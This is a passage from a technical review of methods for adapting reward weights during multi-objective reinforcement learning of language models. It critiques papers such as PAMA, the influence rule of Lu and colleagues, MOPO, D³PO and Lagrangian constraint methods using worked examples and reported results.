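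The comparison in the table doesn't include a fixed weighted sum. Li and colleagues tested one separately against P-GAPO, a variant that lets the developer set preferences. P-GAPO drops the minimum-norm step and adds up gradients of equal length, multiplied by preferences λᵢ that stay fixed:

d = λ₁g₁/‖g₁‖ + … + λ_K g_K/‖g_K‖

With two objectives and equal preferences, this is the same update as GAPO with p = 1. With unequal preferences, it no longer guarantees that every objective improves. Li and colleagues trained models with helpfulness preferences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In most cases, P-GAPO did better than the fixed weighted sum at 0.4 and 0.6, while the fixed sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Unequal reward scales may have hurt the fixed sum at the two more balanced preferences. Like MO-GRPO and GDPO, P-GAPO removes the effect of a reward's scale, so fixed weights on rescaled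 rewards would have been a closer comparison.

Storing the full gradient of every objective takes too much memory for a large model, so Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the last layer. The guarantee of improving every objective therefore covers only changes to that layer. Objectives that agree in the last layer could still conflict in earlier ones.

### PAMA: minimum norm on advantages

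He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, proposed PAMA, which avoids separate gradients altogether. The gradient for each objective is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of the response's probability, and only the advantages differ between objectives. He and Maghsudi use this to derive an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient, then choose the weights that minimise the part of the bound containing the advantages:

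minimise (α₁A₁ + … + α_K A_K)²

The trainer already has the advantages, so computing the weights takes almost no extra work. Because each advantage is a single number, their weighted average can take any value between the smallest and the largest. The best value is zero if that range includes zero, and the smallest advantage if all of them are positive.

PAMA also sets every negative advantage to zero, using a modified PPO that He and Maghsudi call Noon PPO (for "no negative"). The combined advantage then always equals the smallest individual advantage. For example, a response with advantages of 1.2 for harmlessness and 0.3 for length gets a combined advantage of 0.3. If its advantage for length were −0.1, the combined advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the response.

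This can stop training too early. He and Maghsudi leave the averaging over samples out of their derivation, but the formula for single numbers suggests that the rule applies to each response separately. If it does, training can stall when the possible responses are A = (1, 0), B = (0.4, 0.4) and C = (0, 1) and the baselines are the model's current averages. While the model still writes all three, A is below average on the second objective and C on the first. B can't be above average on both, because the two averages would have to be below 0.4 and they always add up to at least 0.8. PAMA therefore reinforces none of them. A model that writes them equally often stays at (0.47, 0.47), although writing B less often would improve both averages.

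He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but the example contradicts this if the rule applies to each response. They treat the policy as a single probability in the proof, so the gradients of all objectives lie along one line. A language model distributes probability over many responses, so the gradients may not lie along one line.

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, a minimum-norm baseline, by training a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write long, positive film reviews. PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for fixed weights and 1.47 and 1.19 for MGDA-UB. The training curves over eight seeds show the same order.

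The result for the largest model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, is less favourable. The objectives were harmlessness and length, with longer responses scoring higher. These are the rewards on the test set:

| | MGDA-UB | Fixed weights | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

PAMA did best on harmlessness and worst on length. None of the three results dominates another, so they don't support He and Maghsudi's claim that PAMA optimises both objectives where the other methods fail. This experiment and one with a 1.5-billion-parameter model each used a single random seed.

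The experiments also can't separate the effect of PAMA's weights from that of Noon PPO, which sets negative advantages to zero. MGDA-UB uses ordinary PPO, which keeps them. He and Maghsudi don't report a direct test, which would compare PAMA's weights with fixed weights using Noon PPO for both.

### A multiplier for extending the front

Lu and colleagues proposed two methods, one for developers who already have preferences and one for developers who don't. They tested both mainly on Qwen3-8B and Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the objectives.

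The method for developers with preferences keeps the reward weights fixed. After every training step, the trainer evaluates the model on a validation set and calculates how much the new result adds to the hypervolume of the Pareto-optimal results so far. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(gain in hypervolume)

The multiplier is 0.5 if there is no gain, 0.65 for a gain of 0.1, and close to 2 for a very large gain. Rewards of zero made responses longer and less accurate, probably because an entropy penalty then dominated the updates, so Lu and colleagues set the minimum at 0.5.

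Because every reward gets the same multiplier, the balance between the objectives doesn't change. In REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, the multiplier scales the update, much like a temporary change in the learning rate. It does the same in RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. In standard GRPO, the multiplier has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to all the rewards in a group.

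The multiplier would matter if Lu and colleagues had switched off the division by the standard deviation, but they don't list this among their GRPO settings. The next table gives accuracy, response length in tokens, and clarity for their GRPO runs, each averaged over the run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints.

| Weights | Without multiplier | With multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
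| Balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |

If the multiplier cancels, the two columns come from the same method and differ only by chance. Their differences, up to 0.018 in accuracy, about 80 tokens in length and 0.02 in clarity, would then show how much results vary between runs. Lu and colleagues report large variation between identical runs only with REINFORCE at a constant learning rate, but they give no spread for the other algorithms.

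With REINFORCE, the multiplier improved all three measures for the accuracy-focused and efficiency-focused weights, but lowered accuracy and clarity for the balanced ones. Lu and colleagues ran each REINFORCE setting three times, including the baselines, and reported the run that converged fastest. This treats the multiplier and the baselines equally, but doesn't show how much the runs differed. With RLOO, the multiplier improved all three measures only for the balanced weights. Across the three algorithms, the multiplier increased the average number of steps needed to reach the front by 0.2.

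The balanced weights produced the highest multipliers under REINFORCE but did worse than the other two settings. Lu and colleagues suggest that large multipliers made the updates too aggressive. This fits the view that the multiplier changes the step size.

### The influence rule

The second method by Lu and colleagues does change the balance between objectives. At each step, the trainer computes a gradient for every objective and an influence score:

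Iᵢ = gᵢ·(g₁ + … + g_K)

This equals the squared length of the objective's own gradient plus its dot products with all the others. An objective scores highly if the model can still improve on it quickly, or if improving it also helps the others. The trainer then updates the weights,

wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(η Iᵢ / μ)

and rescales them to add up to 1. Here η is the learning rate and μ controls how slowly the weights move.

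Lu and colleagues derive the rule by asking which weights would most increase the sum of all objectives after the next step. With weights w, the model's parameters move by η(w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K). To first order, this raises the sum J₁ + … + J_K by

η(w₁I₁ + … + w_K I_K)

This expression is linear in the weights, so maximizing it puts all the weight on the objective with the highest influence. To prevent the weights from jumping to a single objective, the method adds a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Maximizing the expression with this penalty gives the exponential update.

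For g₁ = (3, −1) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the sum of the gradients is (2, 0), so the influence scores are 6 and −2. With η/μ = 0.1, one update changes the weights from equal to 0.69 and 0.31. Equal weights already harmed the second objective, and the new weights harm it more. Minimum-norm weighting would instead lower the first weight to 0.3. The influence rule can therefore harm an objective that minimum-norm weighting would protect.

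The two methods also treat saturation differently. Once the model has mastered an objective, that objective's gradient and therefore its influence are near zero, so it loses weight to any objective with positive influence. In the main experiment, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. A likely explanation is that accuracy and clarity raise each other's influence. In separate runs, training on accuracy alone and on clarity alone produced similar models, while training on conciseness alone produced a model that diverged from both.

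Lu and colleagues also prove that the weights can't drift apart without limit. After T steps, each weight is proportional to its starting value multiplied by exp(the sum of η Iᵢ/μ over all steps). If no gradient is longer than C and the values of η/μ add up to at most ℓ, then for any two objectives

wᵢ/wⱼ ≤ (starting ratio) × exp(2KC²ℓ)

This rules out weights of exactly zero, but the limit is loose. With three objectives, C = 1 and ℓ = 1, one weight could become 403 times as large as another. The theorem also doesn't show that the weights settle at good values, although Lu and colleagues describe them as converging to a valid equilibrium. The theorem requires the learning rate to shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite in an endless run. The main experiment used a decaying schedule, but the tests on other datasets and models used a constant learning rate, which doesn't meet this condition.

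### Results and possible explanations

Lu and colleagues compared the influence rule with fixed accuracy-focused, balanced and efficiency-focused weights. The table gives the range over these three settings.

| Algorithm | Measure | Influence rule | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy | 0.836 | 0.830–0.836 |
| | Tokens | 650 | 831–861 |
| | Clarity | 0.980 | 0.948–0.960 |
| REINFORCE | Accuracy | 0.802 | 0.755–0.764 |
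| | Tokens | 1,202 | 1,336–1,375 |
| | Clarity | 0.868 | 0.825–0.850 |
| RLOO | Accuracy | 0.820 | 0.815–0.830 |
| | Tokens | 701 | 824–1,100 |
| | Clarity | 0.980 | 0.905–0.940 |

Under GRPO, the rule matched the best accuracy while shortening responses by more than a fifth. Averaged over the three algorithms, it also reached its Pareto-optimal checkpoints 6.1 steps sooner, after about 63 steps, but each step takes more computation.

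The rule's derivation makes these gains harder to explain, because the rule is designed to maximise the plain sum of the objectives, which is also what training with fixed equal weights maximises. If training always found the best model for its weights, no adaptive rule could beat equal weights on that sum. Any real advantage must therefore come from the changing weights helping an imperfect training run get further in a limited number of steps.

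Part of that advantage could come from larger steps. Because the weights add up to 1, moving weight towards a longer gradient usually makes the combined gradient longer. In the two-parameter example, putting all the weight on g₁ raises the sum of the objectives by 6 per unit of learning rate, compared with 2 for equal weights, but it also moves the parameters 3.2 times as far. Equal weights do slightly better per unit of distance, at 2 compared with 1.9, because they move the parameters along g₁ + g₂, the direction that raises the sum fastest. A developer could therefore get much of the same benefit from equal weights and a higher learning rate. However, Lu and colleagues cap the gradient's length at 1, which would limit this effect.

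The training settings may also have hurt the fixed-weight baselines. Lu and colleagues effectively disabled clipping for both the influence rule and its baselines to keep the combined gradient linear in the weights, as the derivation assumes, and they report that this improved training. They also used a decaying learning rate. Most of the baselines for the hypervolume method, which had normal clipping and a constant learning rate, did much better on length.

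Under GRPO, for example, the efficiency-focused weights with normal settings gave an accuracy of 0.837, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost identical to the influence rule's 0.836, 650 and 0.980. With the modified settings, the same weights gave 842 tokens, so the change in settings accounts for the whole difference in length. Under RLOO, the efficiency-focused weights with normal settings gave an accuracy of 0.830, 565 tokens and a clarity of 0.967. These responses were more accurate and shorter than the influence rule's, but slightly less clear. Under REINFORCE, the balanced weights with normal settings gave an accuracy of 0.798, 872 tokens and a clarity of 0.994. The influence rule was barely more accurate and its responses were 330 tokens longer, although the fixed-weight result comes from the fastest-converging of three runs.

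In these comparisons across settings, the influence rule hasn't clearly beaten well-trained fixed weights. It may still be useful, because Lu and colleagues don't report full results for it with normal clipping. They also tested only three fixed settings, with accuracy weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5. A useful control would fix the weights at their average values from the influence rule's own run. The accuracy-focused setting gave conciseness a weight of 0.25, close to the 0.2 that the rule settled on, and still produced responses of 831 tokens. This suggests that the final weight on conciseness alone doesn't explain the rule's shorter responses, but they could come from either changing the weights during training or variation between runs.

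Lu and colleagues score conciseness by comparing a response's length with the average length of earlier responses in the run. This standard shifts as the model's response lengths change, so the same response could pass in one run and fail in another, which makes runs harder to compare. The clarity score checks for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second", so a model can improve it without explaining anything better.

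Lu and colleagues also compared their methods with PAMA, which reached an accuracy of only 0.34 to 0.38. They wrote their own version of PAMA because He and Maghsudi's code wasn't public. PAMA's responses averaged more than 1,900 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048, so many were probably cut off before giving an answer. PAMA may have failed because its combined advantage is zero whenever all responses score the same on any objective. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the influence rule.

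The wider tests covered algebra problems from the MATH dataset, three more models and SafeSQL, a benchmark in which the model writes database queries. The two objectives in SafeSQL are returning the right data and resisting attacks that insert malicious commands. Lu and colleagues present these results only as plots, in which both methods reach better trade-offs than the baseline and the influence rule does best overall. For Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, clarity quickly reached its maximum, so the plot of accuracy against clarity shrank to a single point.

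The gains were limited for two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues attribute this to saturation from earlier training or to limited model capacity. We would expect this result if the rule mainly speeds up learning, because faster learning can't remove a trade-off the model already faces.

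## Can changing the weights reach trade-offs that fixed weights cannot?

If a run with changing weights ends with both the model and the weights steady, the gradients at the final model balance under the final weights, just as they would in a run that used those weights throughout. This limits what changing the weights can achieve, but leaves two possible ways to reach trade-offs that fixed weights cannot. The developer can save models before the run ends, or the changes in the weights can act as feedback that holds the model where fixed weights would not.

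### Where a settled run must end

Let the weights approach final values w₁*, …, w_K* and let the parameters approach final values θ*. Each update moves the parameters by the learning rate times w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K, where gᵢ is the gradient of objective i. If the gradients change smoothly with the parameters, this sum approaches

w₁*g₁(θ*) + … + w_K*g_K(θ*)

If this limit weren't zero, every late update would push the parameters in nearly the same direction and they would never converge. So the limit must be zero, and θ* is a stationary point of the fixed-weight problem with weights w*.

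A KL penalty only adds another gradient to the sum. GDPO rescales the rewards separately for each prompt, so it ends at a stationary point of a problem whose weights differ between prompts. The argument fails if the learning rate shrinks so fast that the parameters can travel only a limited distance, because the run can then stop before it reaches a stationary point.

However, a stationary point can be a minimum or a saddle point instead of a maximum, and a fixed-weight run would drift away from either. Changing the weights can therefore produce a new final model only by holding the model at such a point or by never letting the run settle.

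### A front that is all dent

Consider a model that makes two choices in every response: whether to explain the first step of a solution, and whether to explain the second. It explains each step with probability x and makes the choices independently. One reward is 1 if the response explains both steps, and the other is 1 if it explains neither. The average scores are

J₁ = x² and J₂ = (1 − x)²

Raising x improves the first score and lowers the second, so every x from 0 to 1 gives a point on the Pareto front. All but the two endpoints lie below the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For example, at x = 0.5 the scores are (0.25, 0.25).

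The front has a dent even though the model chooses at random, because it can't coordinate its two choices. A model that explained both steps half the time and neither step the other half would average (0.5, 0.5). A real language model reads its first step before it writes the second, so it could learn to do this. The example represents any coordination that a particular network fails to learn.

With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sum is wx² + (1 − w)(1 − x)², and its slope is

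2(x − (1 − w))

The slope is zero at x = 1 − w, negative below that point and positive above it, so every interior stationary point is a minimum. If each training step adds 0.05 times the slope to x, the distance from this minimum grows by 10% per step. With equal weights, a model that starts at x = 0.6 reaches x = 1 in 17 steps. Other fixed weights move the minimum, but the model still moves to one end.

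### Travelling across the dent

A model can still pass through the middle as it moves from one end to the other. If training starts at x = 0.05 with all the weight on the first objective, x reaches 0.96 after 31 steps. If the trainer saves the model after every step, five of the saved models have x between 0.4 and 0.6. The model saved after step 24 scores (0.24, 0.26). Moving all the weight to the second objective then moves x back toward 0. The trainer must make this switch before x reaches 1, because a model that always explains both steps never produces the alternative and can't learn from it.

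Researchers in evolutionary optimisation have used this effect since at least 2001. Their algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them at random and select the best. In *Adapting Weighted Aggregation for Multiobjective Evolution Strategies*, Jin, Okabe and Sendhoff (2001) tried both giving each candidate new random weights in every generation and changing the weights periodically. Both methods brought the population to the Pareto front, but the population did not retain all the good solutions, so they kept a separate archive of undominated ones. *Dynamic Weighted Aggregation for Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2001) claims that this approach can find the whole front in one run, whether the front is convex or concave.

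Jin, Okabe and Sendhoff (2003), in *Solving Three-Objective Optimization Problems Using Evolutionary Dynamic Weighted Aggregation*, extended the method to three objectives and explained why it works. Changing the weights is equivalent to rotating the front about the origin, and the population moves along the front as it turns. They describe every point on the front as "dynamically capturable" but not necessarily "statically stable". In our example, x = 0.5 is capturable but not stable.

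Their explanation also requires solutions with similar scores to have similar parameters, so that a search in small steps can follow the front. They say that the speed of the weight change determines how finely the search scans the front. This is true where the best solution changes gradually with the weights. Inside the dent in our example, the model moves from one end towards the other however slowly the weights change, so the learning rate and the time between saves determine the spacing of the saved models.

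Changing the weights can also make a search worse. Decomposition-based evolutionary algorithms divide a problem into many subproblems, each with its own weights. According to *A Weight Adaptation Trigger Mechanism in Decomposition-based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2025), evenly spread weights work well on regular fronts, and adapting them there can replace weights that would have been best. Its algorithm builds up an archive to learn the front's shape and checks whether to change the weights only after the search stagnates.

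### What a checkpoint front proves

A checkpoint front is a Pareto front drawn from models saved during one training run. Each trade-off on it belongs to a saved model that the developer can deploy. If the developer needs only one good compromise, it doesn't matter whether further training would have preserved it.

It doesn't prove that the changing weights were necessary. In our example, a run from x = 0.05 with a fixed weight of 0.97 on the first objective also crosses the whole dent, because the minimum for that weight is at x = 0.03. A fair comparison saves models equally often from the fixed-weight runs. If one method's checkpoints are compared with another method's final models, trade-offs may appear unique to the first method even though the second also passed through them. Lu and colleagues at least reported averages over Pareto-optimal checkpoints for both their methods and their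 baselines.

Selecting the checkpoints with the best scores favors those that scored high by luck. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 83% and each is tested on a different set of 500 problems, the standard error of each score is 1.7 points. The best of the 20 would then score about 86% on average. Checkpoints tested on the same problems share some of this error, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. A developer can correct for this by retesting the selected checkpoints on new problems.

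Dominated models don't reduce hypervolume, so it doesn't reveal this kind of unreliability. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a model that takes the user's weights as an input can get a high hypervolume by landing near the front only some of the time. The paper also reports the proportion of the model's solutions that no other solution dominates. For a training run, the corresponding figure would be the share of checkpoints on the front, which indicates how much the result depends on stopping at the right moment.

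### Holding the model in the middle

Choosing the weights based on the current scores can keep the model near x = 0.5 instead of letting it pass through. Suppose the trainer puts all the weight on whichever objective has the lower average score. Below x = 0.5 this is the first objective, so x rises, and above 0.5 it is the second, so x falls. Once x is within η of 0.5, where η is the learning rate, it stays within η of 0.5.

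The drawback is constant jitter. At a learning rate of 0.05, x stays between 0.45 and 0.55, and each score stays between about 0.20 and 0.30. A rate of 0.005 narrows the range of scores to 0.245–0.255, but the model takes about ten times as many steps to reach that range. The fixed-point argument doesn't apply directly because the weights never settle, but the model stays near the stationary point for equal weights.

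This feedback rule is a simple way to maximise the lowest score, which is the max-min goal. A Chebyshev score generalises it by minimising the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal importance, the best x is again 0.5. If shortfalls on the first objective count double, the best x solves

2(1 − x²) = 1 − (1 − x)²

which gives x = 0.73 and scores of (0.54, 0.07). By varying the importance, a developer can select any point on this front, including those that no weighted sum would select.

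A smoothed version of the max-min goal avoids the sudden switches. It maximises

−τ log(exp(−J₁/τ) + exp(−J₂/τ))

where a smaller τ brings the value closer to the lowest score. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, with weights

wᵢ = exp(−Jᵢ/τ) / (exp(−J₁/τ) + exp(−J₂/τ))

At x = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, the first objective gets a weight of only 0.12, and x moves back towards 0.5. At the same x with τ = 1, its weight is 0.45, which is too high to stop x from rising. For this front, the feedback keeps x in the middle only if τ is below 0.5.

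If τ and the steps are small enough, the model converges to x = 0.5 and the weights to w = 0.5. The fixed-point argument now applies in full, since x = 0.5 is the stationary point for equal weights. But this point is a minimum of the weighted reward, and the model stays there only because the weights change whenever x moves. If the developer froze the weights at 0.5, any small disturbance would grow until the model reached one end.

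### Which adaptive rules provide this feedback?

The table shows the same test for the rules from the previous two sections, with x starting at 0.6 and assuming large groups and small steps.

| Rule | Movement from x = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| GRPO with fixed equal weights | To 1 |
| GDPO with fixed equal weights | To 1 |
| SAW, with GRPO or GDPO | Back to 0.5 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75, with GDPO | Back to 0.5 |
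| Influence rule of Lu and colleagues | To 1 |
| Minimum norm | None |

SAW and the saturation-aware rule keep the model in the middle because they reduce an objective's weight quickly enough as its score rises. The saturation-aware rule restores the balance only when its exponent γ is above 0.5, because after GDPO's normalisation the upward and downward pushes on x are proportional to (1 − J₁)^(γ − 0.5) and (1 − J₂)^(γ − 0.5). Plain GDPO (γ = 0) therefore moves the model away from the middle.

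When SAW is used with GDPO, its factor of σ/μ cancels GDPO's division by σ, which leaves each response's deviation from the mean divided by μ. If all prompts have the same statistics, the update follows the gradient of log J₁ + log J₂, so SAW maximises the product of the average scores.

The influence rule instead moves weight to the objective that is already ahead. At x = 0.6, its influence scores are 0.48 for the first objective and −0.32 for the second, so the first gains weight. Minimum-norm weighting leaves the model where it is, because the two gradients point in opposite directions and no step improves both objectives.

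### Turning a non-linear goal into linear problems

If the model can mix policies, staying at x = 0.5 is a poor result, because alternating between the two ends doubles both average scores. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use changing weights to find such mixtures. They combine the average scores z₁, …, z_m with the formula

(α₁z₁^p + … + α_m z_m^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

where the α values are importance weights that add up to 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of p make low scores count for more, and in the limit p = −∞ only the lowest score counts. With equal importance and p = 0.5, scores of (1, 0) give 0.25, while (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5.

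The developer chooses a required value c, and all score vectors that reach it form a convex target set. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current linear weights.
2. Estimate its average scores and average them with those of the earlier policies.
3. Find the point in the target set closest to this running average.
4. Use the direction from the average to that point, rescaled to add up to 1, as the next weights.

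Each round is an ordinary weighted-sum problem that existing methods can solve, and only the weights change between rounds. At the end, the algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies.

Suppose the target in our example is an average of at least 0.5 on both objectives, and the first weights favour the first objective. The first policy scores (1, 0). The closest point in the target set is (1, 0.5), so all the weight goes to the second objective, and the next policy scores (0, 1). The two policies average (0.5, 0.5), which meets the target after two rounds. The small-step feedback rule reacts to the same imbalance but holds one model at (0.25, 0.25). The results differ because this method trains each policy fully and then mixes them.

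Xiong and Singh prove that the mixture comes almost as close to the target as the best possible policy. One part of the remaining gap shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, and the other shrinks as 1/√n with n preference comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses well. The proof requires each reward to be a linear function of known features, an assumption they describe as purely theoretical.

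The developer also has to choose a sensible c. For the max-min goal, let c* be the highest value that a policy can reach or exceed on every objective, after subtracting the KL penalty. If the chosen c differs from c*, the policy closest to the target can fall short of c* by up to (√m + 1) times the difference. With two objectives (m = 2), an error of 0.1 in c could lead to a shortfall of about 0.24.

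The experiments used a version of the algorithm that needs less computation. Xiong and Singh fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA2-7B for each of three objectives: harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They then combined the copies with MOD, which multiplies the probabilities the copies assign to a response, each raised to the power of its objective's weight. Changing the weights therefore needed no further training. They ran seven rounds and used 100 training samples to estimate the average scores.

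The next table shows the distance from the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness, with p = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Lower is better. MOPO is Xiong and Singh's method. MOD uses the importance weights directly as linear weights. RS averages the models themselves, and AR trains on the non-linear formula applied to each response's rewards.

| Importance weights | MOPO | MOD | RS | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
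| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

MOPO came closest to the target in every case but one. Its advantage over MOD was much smaller for harmlessness and humour, where the two were within 0.01 of each other for three of the five importance weights and MOD was slightly ahead for one of them.

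These results don't show that MOPO reached trade-offs beyond the range of fixed weights. The practical version averages the directions instead of mixing the policies, so every model it produces is a MOD model with a single set of weights. It did better than the MOD baseline because it searched for weights that suit the target, while the baseline used the importance weights unchanged. A closer comparison would run MOD with seven fixed weight settings and keep the model nearest the target.

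The comparison with AR is also uneven. AR maximises the average of a non-linear score for each response, while the table reports a non-linear function of the averages, and these two goals can favour different policies. Xiong and Singh also had to replace negative rewards with zero for AR, and they suggest this may have removed much of its gradient.

### Why non-linear formulas failed inside PPO

In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried to reach concave regions by building non-linear formulas into PPO. They trained simulated robots with a single model that takes the preference weights as input. They report that all four of their attempts failed, but give no scores.

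The first replaced the weighted sum of the objectives' PPO losses with a log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum. A sharp setting put nearly all the weight on one objective and made training unstable, while a mild setting behaved like an ordinary weighted sum. The second added to each advantage a bonus based on the gap between a good solution in an archive and the model's predicted return. The third used Nash bargaining, a theory of fair division, to give each objective a weight inversely proportional to its predicted return above a minimum level, so small errors in low predictions caused large swings in the weights. The fourth used a non-linear formula only where PPO wasn't clipping the update, which caused abrupt changes whenever an objective crossed the clipping limit.

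Ambadkar and colleagues give one explanation for all four. They argue that PPO's clipping limit suits updates proportional to the advantage. A non-linear formula makes the update's size depend on the data in other ways, so the same limit becomes too loose in some directions and too tight in others.

This is plausible for weights that swing between small batches of data, but some of the attempts had more specific problems. The log-sum-exp formula was applied to the PPO losses, which don't measure performance on each objective. At the start of an update, each loss depends only on the average advantage, which normalisation sets to about zero for every objective, so the formula could not be used to identify the objective furthest behind.

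Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that the archive bonus was the same for every action in a given state. Adding a bonus like this is similar to changing the baseline, so before clipping it adds noise without pulling the model towards the archived solution.

The Nash weights depended on the predicted return from each individual state, but the gradient of the log of the Nash product depends only on the model's overall average on each objective. Ambadkar and colleagues found that global estimates stabilised the weights, but rejected them because they "removed the adaptivity". However, weights based on global averages would still change as the model improved, as SAW's weights do.

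Their results therefore don't rule out non-linear goals in PPO. A trainer could compute the weights from average scores before each update and hold them constant until the next one. PPO would then receive an ordinary weighted sum, as in each round of Xiong and Singh's algorithm.

Another option is to apply the formula to the rewards before PPO calculates advantages. Jiang and colleagues combine PPO with a smoothed Chebyshev score to approximate non-convex fronts in simulated city planning. For a language model with a grader that scores finished responses, applying the formula to the rewards would change the goal as well as the method. In the three-response example, applying max-min to each response's scores selects B, as the product of the scores did, while applying it to the average scores selects an equal mixture of A and C.

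Ambadkar and colleagues' method, D³PO, keeps linear weights but changes where PPO applies them. It clips each objective's update separately and then adds up the results. It also includes a term that encourages different behaviour for different preferences. On a simulated humanoid robot that trades speed against energy use, clipping the weighted sum as usual gave a hypervolume of 150,000. Normalising the advantages separately before adding them raised this to 267,000, and clipping the objectives separately raised it to 376,000. The gains were smaller on two other robots. These figures are averages over five seeds.

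Separate clipping doesn't always follow the weighted sum. In one example from Ambadkar and colleagues, an action has advantages of 1 and −0.9 on two equally weighted objectives, so its combined advantage is 0.05. Once the action's probability has risen past the clipping limit, ordinary PPO stops increasing it. Separate clipping removes only the first objective's gradient, so the second objective's gradient makes the action less likely even though the combined advantage is positive. Ambadkar and colleagues consider this the correct response to a conflict between objectives, but it changes what the nominal weights mean.

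The humanoid results suggest that a sparse or poor front can come from how PPO processes conflicting objectives, even when linear weights could reach much better trade-offs. The geometrical limit still applies to D³PO, which Ambadkar and colleagues expect to find only the convex extremes of a concave front such as the one in Deep Sea Treasure.

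## What happens when a weight is adjusted to enforce a limit?

None of the adaptive rules for GRPO lets a developer fix the final trade-off in advance. Yet developers often know what result they need on one objective, such as an average length below 500 tokens, and want the best result on another within that limit. The usual method raises the weight on the limited objective while the model misses the limit and lowers it while the model meets the limit with room to spare.

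### From a weight to a price

With two objectives, the problem is to maximise J₁ subject to J₂ ≥ b, where b is a floor that the developer chooses. The Lagrangian method turns this into a weighted sum,

J₁ + λ(J₂ − b)

and updates λ, the Lagrange multiplier, after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(b − J₂))

Here η is the step size. For a ceiling, such as a maximum length, the two differences change sign.

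Suppose the best achievable results lie on the curve J₁ = 1 − J₂². For a given λ, the weighted sum J₁ + λJ₂ is highest at J₂ = λ/2, so a floor of 0.8 on J₂ brings λ to 1.6 and J₁ to 0.36. This λ is also the rate at which J₁ falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.01 lowers J₁ by about 0.016. A fixed weight of 1.6 would produce the same model, but the developer would have to find that number by trial and error.

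AdaReward also lets the developer set targets, but it barely lowers a weight once the model passes the target, so it can't hold a score at the target. The Lagrangian rule can lower λ to zero, which suits a developer who gains nothing from exceeding the floor, but not one who would value a model safer than required. If no model can reach the floor, λ grows without limit and J₁ eventually has almost no effect on training.

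### Why the multiplier can swing forever

The method is less reliable when the front is straight. Suppose a model writes an accurate response with probability p and a brief one otherwise, so that J₁ = p and J₂ = 1 − p. With a floor of 0.5 on brevity, the best policy is p = 0.5. The weighted sum is

p + λ(1 − p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ

The best p is 1 when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1. When λ = 1, every p gives the same value. Therefore, no fixed weight makes p = 0.5 the only best choice.

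Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.3, and the trainer finds the best p in every round. The model writes only accurate responses for seven rounds while λ rises to 1.05. It then writes only brief ones, λ falls to 0.9, and the model alternates between the two from then on. After 100 rounds, J₂ averages 0.47 over all rounds, but the last model's J₂ is either 0 or 1.

The average approaches the floor because λ accumulates the shortfalls. If λ starts at 0, then after T rounds λ is at least η times the sum of b − J₂ over those rounds, so the average shortfall is at most λ/(ηT). This bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, as long as λ stays bounded. It applies to the average over the sequence of models and not to the last model, which is usually the one the developer deploys.

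Training in small steps doesn't remove the swings. Suppose each step adds 0.1(1 − λ) to p and 0.1(p − 0.5) to λ. Starting from p = 0.6 and λ = 1, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps, and each circle is about 37% wider than the last. The multiplier peaks as the model returns to the floor, so it is still too high at that point and pushes the model past it.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in another. The agent can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available in each place. They conclude that no fixed combination of rewards can produce the right policy. More precisely, the right policy does maximise the weighted sum when both multipliers are 1, but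 so does every other policy, which leaves the same arbitrary choice along an edge that Lu, Herman and Yu described.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use control theory to explain the swings. The usual update is integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing.

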